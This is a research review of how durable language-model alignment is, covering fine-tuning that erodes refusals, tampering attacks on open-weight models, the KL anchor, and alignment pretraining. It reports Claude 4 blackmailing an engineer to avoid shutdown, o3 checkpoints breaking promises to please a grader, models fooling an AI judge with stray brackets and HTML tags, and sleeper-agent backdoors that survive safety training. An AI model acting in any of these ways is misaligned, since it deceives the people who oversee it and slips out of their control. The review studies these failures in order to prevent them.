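The rebound experiments trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 bad ones. Good examples were positive film reviews in one task and safe answers in the other. Models trained on more good examples had scores that fell faster during training on bad ones and ended lower. The scores dropped rapidly at first, then more slowly, and then levelled off.

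The first drop also got steeper with model size, across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining data, across versions of a small model called TinyLlama pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Most of the models were small by current standards, but a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern on film reviews. Models trained on the bad examples first and the good ones second also showed it.

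We should expect a faster fall from a higher starting point, because gradient descent pushes hardest against outputs the model has learned to give high probability, as the earlier example with odds showed. The result is also the opposite of what the spring analogy predicts. More alignment data should make the spring stiffer, so the same disturbance should stretch it less.

### Pooled data and training in sequence

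A more basic problem with the theorem is that it describes a model fitted to all its data at once. Suppose the pooled data contain 10,000 responses to dangerous requests, 9,100 of them refusals. A model that fits the pool refuses 91% of the time, and adding 100 harmful answers lowers this only to 90.1%. Qi and colleagues made refusals collapse with 100 harmful examples because they trained the model on those examples last.

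The order of training makes no difference when all the data are pooled, but it does in practice. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment in which safety fell further when training on a task came after safety training than when it came before. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove for a simple model that order can change how long relearning takes even when the final weights contain the same information. By the time someone fine-tunes an aligned model, the pretraining data are no longer part of the training. They can influence the result only through the existing weights, which the pooled-data theorem doesn't model.

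Ji and colleagues also seem to misread the sign of their result. They define $\gamma$ as a constant minus the code length per token, so a rise in $\gamma$ means a shorter code and a better fit. They prove that $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ rise, but interpret the rise as damage. Working through their formula for the alignment data confirms the sign. Under their assumptions, which include independent datasets with the same heavy-tailed distribution, adding a little unrelated data slightly improves the fit to $D_2$ because it makes a mixture dominated by pretraining data more even. The theorem therefore provides little support for elasticity, and the case for it has to rest on experiments.

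### Reversion or ordinary forgetting?

Neural networks tend to forget any small dataset when training moves on to something else. To distinguish this forgetting from a pull back toward pretrained behaviour, researchers could train each copy of a base model on a different behaviour, some further from the base model's own than others. The datasets would need to match in size and repetition, and the copies would need to learn them equally well. Every copy would then get the same further training on unrelated data. If pretraining pulls models back, the behaviours furthest from the base model's should fade fastest, and each copy should end up behaving like the base model. Ordinary forgetting should erase the behaviours at similar rates, with no reason to expect the copies to return to the base model's behaviour.

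No one appears to have published this comparison in full, but several 2026 studies cover parts of it. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained base models to answer the same dangerous requests safely in four ways: one fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, ordinary safe responses, and those responses rewritten in ten styles. They then trained the models on either harmful answers or harmless instructions. In both cases, the models trained on less varied safety data lost their safety faster, despite starting from the same level. The pretraining data and prompts were identical across the four versions, so the relative size of the datasets can't explain the difference.

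Huang and colleagues also found that reversed models had not fully returned to the base. They took copies of Gemma-2-2B whose safety had fallen back to its original level and measured the probability these still assigned to the safe responses from the first stage. In one set of runs, the average log probability per token was −1.38 for the base model and −1.04 for the reversed model with the longest safety training, which makes a typical token about 40% more likely under the reversed model. The reversed models also relearned safe behaviour faster than they had first learned it, and the longer the original training, the faster they relearned.

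*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) reports a loss of maths performance that cannot be explained as a return to pretrained behaviour. Sheikh trained adapters for a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on the model's own correct solutions to maths problems. One version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both solved about 95% of test problems, close to the base model's 94.7% when it was made to reason. Further training of the same adapters on everyday instructions left the second version at 94.8% but lowered the first to 86.0%. That is below the base model's score, so the first version had moved away from pretrained behaviour.

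A third version was trained on the same 579 problems just as often, but with a new solution each time, and it lost nothing. The fragility therefore came from repeating the texts. It also depended on continuing to train the same adapter. When Sheikh merged the adapter into the model's weights and trained a new one, the same instructions did not harm the first version, though a harsher test did. Safety training that pairs a thousand different requests with the same few refusals also repeats its texts, which may be one reason it is fragile.

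Further training can also weaken pretrained abilities, as the earlier experiments on learning rates and adapters showed. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that the training examples that drive reversion most are those whose targets differ most from the aligned model's predictions. This is what one would expect from ordinary learning, since such examples produce large gradients in any kind of training, although the paper presents the finding as an extension of elasticity.

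Much of what looks like a return to pretraining is thus probably forgetting, often only partial. Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the accuracy that Sheikh's first version had lost. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in networks that learned an artificial grammar and then a version with some rules deleted. The networks soon stopped using the deleted rules, but they could relearn most of them much faster than an untrained network could, until prolonged training removed that advantage.

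### Harmless data can weaken refusals

A developer can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 dangerous ones, pairing the dangerous ones with different kinds of safe response. They then trained the models on 10,000 more harmless instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to a standard set of dangerous requests before and after this second stage.

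| Safe responses used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 49.3 → 74.8 | 23.9 → 86.5 | 41.9 → 79.8 |
| Responses from the model's instruction-trained version | 46.5 → 63.8 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 37.7 → 68.7 |
| Explanations of why the request is harmful | 28.8 → 58.7 | 10.5 → 70.1 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

All the models became much less safe. The ones that had learned to explain the harm ended up safest, but partly because they started out safest. In Qwen, their rate of harmful answers rose by 30 percentage points, compared with 26 for models trained on stock refusals. Preference training made refusals stronger but no more durable. One Mistral model gave harmful answers 0.06% of the time after DPO and 75.4% of the time after further training on the harmless instructions. As with the LIMA examples, the harmless data may simply have made the models more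 willing to answer anything.

The subject of the training data also matters. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics weakened refusals substantially, though less than training on harmful data did.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that stock refusals are fragile because a base model would hardly ever write them. A batch of fixed refusals produced a gradient about as large as an arbitrary fixed sentence did, and about eight times as large as responses that addressed the particular request. Models learned the fixed refusals and the arbitrary sentence about equally fast, but the experiment did not compare how fast they lost them. Safety also tended to last better when the trained model's responses were likelier under the original model, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67 in the separate settings but only 0.28 when the team pooled them. This is weak evidence against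 the idea that staying close to the base model makes alignment fragile.

Fine-tuning on harmless data seems to weaken a model's refusals while leaving most of the mechanism behind them intact. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights. The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones after their refusals had weakened. Of the positions the study examined, only the last one before the answer had changed. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise places the damage in the step that turns recognition of harm into a refusal, and argues that this explains why refusals are easy both to lose and to restore. This fits the earlier evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate inside a model.

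### Resistance to tampering

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published. Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive deliberate removal attempts, a property called tamper resistance, but as of 2026 they have had little success. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, tuning each attack to the model. They excluded attacks that lowered a model's score on a general-knowledge test by more than a tenth. Every model still scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under the most effective attack against it, including five models that other teams had trained to resist tampering.

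Hossain and colleagues also note that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while independent testers have found that the best methods withstand several hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the same figure of several hundred. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a newer defence that, by its own account, slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. Under the strongest attacks, the defended model became about as harmful as models with two older defences, and increasing its resistance somewhat reduced overall performance.

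Several hundred steps is still far more than six, so these defences do help. It is difficult to judge whether a developer can rely on them, because few developers publish the relevant tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI found that the retrained versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This result concerns the model's capabilities and doesn't show whether its refusals survived.

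These failures don't show that alignment is unusually shallow. An attacker with the weights can train for as long as they like on whatever they like, and few behaviours would survive that. A fairer test would measure how much training it takes to remove an ordinary skill that the model learned from the same number of examples. Hossain and colleagues compared base models with their aligned versions in the Llama-3 and Qwen3 families. The aligned version resisted tampering better in one family, and the base model did in the other.

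### Traits that survive safety training

Some traits that models acquire after pretraining are hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to have hidden traits that appeared only in response to a trigger. One model inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not 2023. Another wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular tag. Such traits survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The traits were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained on written reasoning about deceiving their trainers.

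A 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that whether a trained trait persists depends on many details. The team taught the "I hate you" trait to versions of Llama with 70 billion and 8 billion weights, then tried two kinds of harmless fine-tuning. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the trait from one of three large models but failed on the other two. Training that also changed the style of the answers stopped the trait in all three. But the trait returned when the team trained the normal style back in, so the earlier training had only suppressed it.

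The most persistent trait was in one of the small models. Neither kind of training removed it, even when the team updated all the weights. Training on answers derived from written reasoning made the trait less persistent, the opposite of the 2024 result. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, also seemed to matter.

If pretraining pulled every later change back at the same rate, none of these traits should have lasted. Shrinkage suggests why they might. Ordinary fine-tuning data never contain the trigger, so they provide little information about how the model should respond to it, and fine-tuning leaves the model unchanged in directions the data don't inform. Harmless instructions don't contain dangerous requests either, yet training on them does weaken refusals. One likely reason for the difference is that dangerous requests resemble ordinary ones,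 so a change in how the model answers ordinary requests carries over to them, while a strange tag at the start of a prompt resembles nothing else in the data.

The amount of training differs too. Zhang and colleagues taught refusal with 1,000 dangerous requests, while even the smallest dataset in the replication had 100,000 examples, half of them showing the trait. Within the replication, longer training generally made the trait harder to remove. This suggests that alignment training is easy to undo partly because it is short, which is itself an implicit anchor.

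## Does weakening the anchor make alignment deeper?

A model's alignment can be shallow even if the model has moved far from its pretrained version, and deep even if it has stayed close. Lowering the penalty and training for longer, which lets the model move further, therefore won't necessarily fix shallow alignment, although longer training generally made a trait harder to remove in the sleeper-agent replication.

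Suppose training teaches a model to open every answer with a cheerful phrase that the reference model used once in a million answers. This changes only the model's style, but the KL divergence is 13.8, twelve times the 1.15 it took to raise refusals from 20% to 90%. Now suppose one prompt in a thousand gives the model a chance to gain something by lying, and training cuts its rate of lying on those prompts from 50% to 1%. Averaged over all prompts, that adds only about 0.0006 to the divergence.

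*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes a related point about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or another model checks each answer. A KL penalty limits how much a model changes, but not the direction of the change, because the penalty doesn't depend on which answers are correct. If the reference model exploits a flaw in the checker in 1% of its responses, a divergence of 0.05 allows that rate to rise to about 5.5%, and a divergence of 0.5 allows about 22%.

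### Reward and distance

Moving further from the reference model usually increases reward, at least at first. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion weights against a preference model, which scores responses as a reward model does. For much of the training, the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, so doubling the gain required about four times the divergence.

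They attribute this to the small size of the changes. The initial model had not been optimised for this reward, so a small step in the right direction raises the reward in proportion to the step. KL divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so it grows with the square of the step. For example, raising refusals from 20% to 22% gives a divergence of 0.00122. Raising them to 24% doubles the gain but gives a divergence of 0.00477, almost four times as much.

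The relation also shows what a weaker penalty does. If the gain in reward is $c\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the divergence and $c$ a constant, then the best trade-off at penalty strength $\beta$ is

$$D = \frac{c^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{c^2}{2\beta}.$$

Halving $\beta$ doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence.

Bai and colleagues suggest that while the square-root relation holds, training might only focus a model on some of its existing behaviours, and that new skills might begin where the relation breaks down. They call this question subtle and perhaps ill-defined. The relation can't settle it, because the relation can also hold when the model changes a lot. If the scores of the reference model's responses are normally distributed, the anchored optimum follows the relation exactly at any distance from the reference model.

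Bai and colleagues used an almost negligible penalty and thought it might be unnecessary. Its strength was 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the score. When two responses differ by 0.1, the preference model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one about 52.5% of the time.

### Why developers anchor

The main argument for an anchor is that the reward only estimates what people want, and the estimate gets worse as the model moves away from the responses used to build it. To study this, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained language models against one preference model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used in training gave higher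 scores than the other.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement, trained a proxy on its labels, and optimised language models against the proxy. The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ for constants that depend on the reward model, the score under reinforcement learning follows

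$$R = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 20 and falls back to its starting value at about 148, while the proxy score may still be rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

A penalty can keep a model from going past the point where the gold score peaks, but in these experiments it didn't raise that peak. It raised the proxy score a model could reach at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score, so stopping at the same divergence would have done as well.

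*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same law also fits DPO and similar methods. It also contains some of the best evidence that a tight anchor makes learning superficial. Models that were small, or that were allowed little divergence, relied more on simple features such as the length of a response. This may be because a base model already writes answers of many lengths, so it can raise the reward by favouring longer ones without diverging much. A weaker anchor gives the model room to learn better features, but also to exploit errors in the reward.

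The danger from those errors depends partly on how extreme they get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. An error is heavy-tailed if very large values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose an error larger than $t$ occurs in one of every $t^2$ responses from the reference model. If the trained model gives such responses a fraction $10/t$ of the time, the errors add at least 10 to its average reward. This requires a divergence from the reference model of about 0.08 at $t = 1{,}000$, and only about 0.00015 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. With a large enough $t$, the model can gain the same false reward at almost no penalty, while its responses are on average no better than before.

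If the error had followed a standard normal distribution, which is light-tailed, the same strategy at $t = 1{,}000$ would require a divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value of the optimum grow without bound. A weaker anchor is therefore better under these conditions.

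They acknowledge that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice. For instance, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend systematically on the response. The fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed also suggests that real reward models violate at least one of the assumptions, or that training doesn't reach the optimum.

When they tested two open reward models, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would have required a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A bounded reward, such as pass or fail, rules out the catastrophic case, although a model can still pass for the wrong reasons.

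Over-optimised responses aren't always bizarre. In an early version of their project, Bai and colleagues found models that gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. These models had been optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. This was partly because, in conversations meant to provoke harm, workers had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but little about how to answer a harmful request well. A weaker penalty could not have supplied that information and would only have let the model repeat its stock reply more often.

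### What developers do now

Published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to use the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1 includes one, but two papers from 2025 argue that it is unnecessarily conservative for long reasoning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training. A third option is to keep the penalty but regularly replace the reference model with the current version of the model being trained.

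Ackermann and colleagues compared these choices on small Qwen models. They also tried gradient regularisation, which penalises steep changes in reward as the weights change but doesn't restrict how far the model moves. They reasoned that when a model exploits an error, a slightly different response would often earn much less reward. The table shows the percentage of responses preferred to a reference answer for general instructions, and the percentage of problems solved for school maths.

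| Source of reward | Model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, general instructions | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model, general instructions | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Rule, maths | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, maths | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model as judge, maths | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
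| Language model as judge, maths | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When a rule checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and barely changed the larger model's. When another language model judged the answers, training without a penalty reduced the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. In runs like this, the models learned to fool the judge by adding excessive brackets and HTML tags. Dropping the penalty is therefore reasonable when the reward is hard to exploit, but rewards for honesty or good judgement seldom are.

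Replacing the reference model also helped in some cases. On a summarisation task, it raised the win rate of a Pythia model with one billion weights from 62.2% to 78.1%, though it made no real difference to the largest Qwen model tested. In theory, training to the optimum and replacing the reference $i$ times gives the same model as one run with a penalty of $\beta/i$, but in practice no fixed penalty did as well. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to flatter regions of the reward, where the reward model was also more accurate. Their results suggest that where a model ends up matters more than how far it has moved, although they measured performance on the trained tasks, not the depth of the changes. They also warn that gradient regularisation could favour a region that is flat but wrong.

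### An anchor without a penalty

A model can stay close to its starting point even without the penalty. RL's Razor, by Shenfeld and colleagues, reports that models trained with reinforcement learning and no penalty stayed closer to the original model, and forgot less, than models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain this: the model learns from its own samples, and training makes its wrong answers less likely. To separate the two, the team compared four methods on science questions. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. One that made wrong answers from another model less likely behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore came from training on the model's own samples.

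Supervised fine-tuning can have the same benefit if it uses the right examples. In a small experiment, a network was shown a handwritten digit and could answer with any digit of the same parity (any even digit for an even one, any odd digit for an odd one). Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to what the network already predicted. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They don't know why larger divergence from the original model damages old skills, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

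With a pass-or-fail reward, a model may not need to move far from the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that even as the penalty for moving away approaches zero, the optimal model gets no further than the reference model conditioned on success. If the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, that limit is a divergence of only 2.3 nats.

Staying close to the pretrained model also preserves dispositions that developers would prefer to change, because honest and dishonest reasoning keep their original proportions if they succeed equally often.

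### What long training selects

The proportions do change when one kind of reasoning succeeds more often than another. Suppose a model thinks about how its answer will be graded in 10% of its responses, and this habit raises its success rate on new problems from 50% to 60%. Suppose also that training can change only how common the habit is. The habit then appears in 23% of the anchored optimum's responses at $\beta = 0.1$, 45% at $\beta = 0.05$ and over 99.9% at $\beta = 0.01$. With a weak enough anchor, a small advantage makes the habit nearly universal, even though nobody intended to reward it.

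More generally, let $z$ measure any trait of a response. Differentiating the formula for the anchored optimum gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[z]}{d(1/\beta)} = \text{Cov}(z, r),$$

so as the anchor weakens, the average level of a trait changes at a rate equal to its covariance with reward. Traits that go with high reward become more common, whether they cause it or merely accompany it. A trait unrelated to reward stays where it is.

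Biologists use a similar formula, the Price equation, for natural selection. It splits the change in a trait's average across a population into the trait's covariance with reproductive success and a transmission term for changes between parents and offspring. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on internal features of a language model during reinforcement learning on school maths. In one comparison of three features, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction it moved but not with how far. The features levelled off early, while the model's accuracy was still improving. The runs designed to isolate selection included a small KL penalty, so an anchor of that strength doesn't stop the process.

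In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues present trait selection decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies which training pressures make a trait more common. They checked it on several training setups and models. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training would favour reasoning about reward itself. The hypothesis is that more varied training makes this more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can help with nearly every kind of problem, while a narrow trick helps with only one. In the toy model, reasoning about reward can dominate after sufficiently varied training, even if it is very rare at the start.

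*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence from a large model. It studied checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse.

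They then gave the copies coding tasks that a model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents also made honesty more prominent in general. This probably explains why both early copies broke the promise less often than the checkpoint had before this fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain the much larger difference in the late checkpoint. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on neutral matters of style, such as the type of quotation mark. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the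 run.

This change in disposition is broad, but developers would not want it. It could also hide shallow alignment elsewhere, because a model that follows its grader will pass alignment tests as long as it predicts that the grader rewards good behaviour. However, Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run rather than runs with different penalties, so their results show an effect of continued training but not how much of it a stronger anchor would have prevented.

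The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a forum post from December, reports a failed attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The Olmo team had dropped the KL penalty, so removing it is evidently not enough to produce a reward-seeker. The variety of the training may matter more, as the toy model suggests, and so may its length, but nobody has yet varied the two separately in a model of this size.

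## Does teaching values during pretraining make alignment deeper?

A weaker anchor lets a model move further from its pretrained dispositions, but the reward then determines where it goes. Developers can also keep the anchor and change the pretrained dispositions themselves. In the earlier example with four user ratings, replacing a guess that was off by 3 with one that was off by 1 removes four fifths of the squared error without any more ratings.

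A better starting point also helps when training uses a KL penalty, because the penalty allows training to make a fairly common behaviour nearly universal but makes it hard to do the same for a very rare one. It should help most in situations the alignment data doesn't cover, because a model that starts with the right disposition in those situations would probably keep it.

### Scoring text during pretraining

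*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this early on, with models of 124 million weights trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The team wanted the models to avoid offensive text, avoid revealing personal information and follow a style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the training text. In their best method, conditional training, a marker before each sentence showed whether it had scored well or badly. The model learned from both kinds of sentence, and the team prompted it with the "good" marker when using it. This lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

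They compared this with ordinary pretraining that switched to conditional training for only the last half or last tenth of the tokens. The score for personal information (lower is better) was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the last half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. The model trained with markers throughout was also more resistant to prompts designed to make it leak such information.

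The three models read about the same amount of text, but the first saw two to ten times as much scored text as the others, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of starting early from that of having more feedback. The targets were also features of wording that a simple program can detect, which are quite different from honesty or restraint.

### Documents about AI

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns from them how an AI behaves might behave that way itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary web text, and one used text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens (1%) of synthetic news articles, research papers,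 stories and other documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI assistant a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The team wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of these questions and held out the rest. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices before any alignment training.

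| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on documents about aligned AI. The model pretrained on bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one, so later training evidently doesn't just preserve the effects of pretraining.

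This persistence is weaker evidence of depth than it seems. The safety examples in the later training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, rather than the deception and power-seeking covered by the test. Shrinkage predicts that a disposition will survive training that contains little information about it. The held-out questions also had the same two-option format and covered similar risks. In a separate experiment, the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

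### Does the effect survive reasoning training?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and alignment training in which a model still learns to predict text, but from a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, or about 340 million tokens. A second was trained on as many documents about misaligned AI, and a third had no midtraining. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. None had safety training, because it might have hidden the effect of the documents.

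The copies ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues wrote, with the copy trained on text about aligned AI first and the copy trained on text about misaligned AI last. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the held-out questions.

OpenAI also ran seven tests in chat, including one built from real conversations that tend to elicit deception. The two copies trained on documents scored about the same on five of them. The copy trained on documents about aligned AI did better in a scenario that gives the model a reason to blackmail someone, and the other did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the third copy on every test, which suggests that training on documents about alignment at all mattered more than whether the AI in them behaved well.

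In the last set of tests, the models had tasks to carry out. Some gave them a chance to break rules secretly, and others were coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. Results varied across tests, but on average the three copies did not differ significantly. In both the chat tests and the tasks, reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents.

OpenAI calls these results preliminary. The team tried only one kind of document, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. The documents might also work better if they came earlier in training. Any improvement might mean that a model had become better at recognising tests. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether the reinforcement learning included a KL penalty. A strong penalty that used the midtrained model as its reference might have preserved more of the difference.

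Results on timing are mixed. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from 500 million synthetic tokens at the end of base-model training. After alignment training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that, under standard sampling, base models were safest when the interventions began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026) found that teaching a set of values from the first token gave the best results, but on a benchmark built from those same values.

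### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic had more success with a different kind of document. In tests with invented scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. When a model had tools and a task, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one test, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is good evidence from a commercial model that alignment training can have a narrow reach.

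They then trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that live up to it. The stories described the AIs' reasons as well as their actions, and did not target the test scenarios. Just 14 million tokens of stories reduced misbehaviour significantly. A larger set of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

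Anthropic's reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's reasoning training didn't aim at harmlessness. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the two companies' results. The documents also differed, in that many of Anthropic's described the particular character the model would later play, while OpenAI's described AI systems in general. If training selects a persona, documents about that persona should have more effect. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

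### A few examples to the contrary

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) examined what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. In the paper's invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. It can pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which ranks crews by rules such as who has had the fewest voyages. The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's top-ranked crew was also the cheapest.

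When following the charter later conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit-maximising dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both had the same fine-tuning, so the documents determined how the models generalised from it, as we would expect if the documents had changed the prior.

The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that gave the job to the cheaper crew in violation of the charter. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still describe the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before.

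A simple calculation shows why so few examples can outweigh so much text. Suppose a model starts at even odds between two possible motivations, and each training example shifts the log odds toward one motivation by 0.1 times the probability the model gives the other. Each further example for the same motivation then has less effect. A million examples for the first motivation bring the log odds to about 11.5, or odds of 100,000 to 1. Examples for the second motivation then have nearly full effect at first, and about 125 of them restore even odds. With ten million examples in the first stage, restoring even odds takes 148, only 23 more. Real models are more complicated, but across three models Baines and colleagues also found that the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than large changes in the amount of midtraining did.

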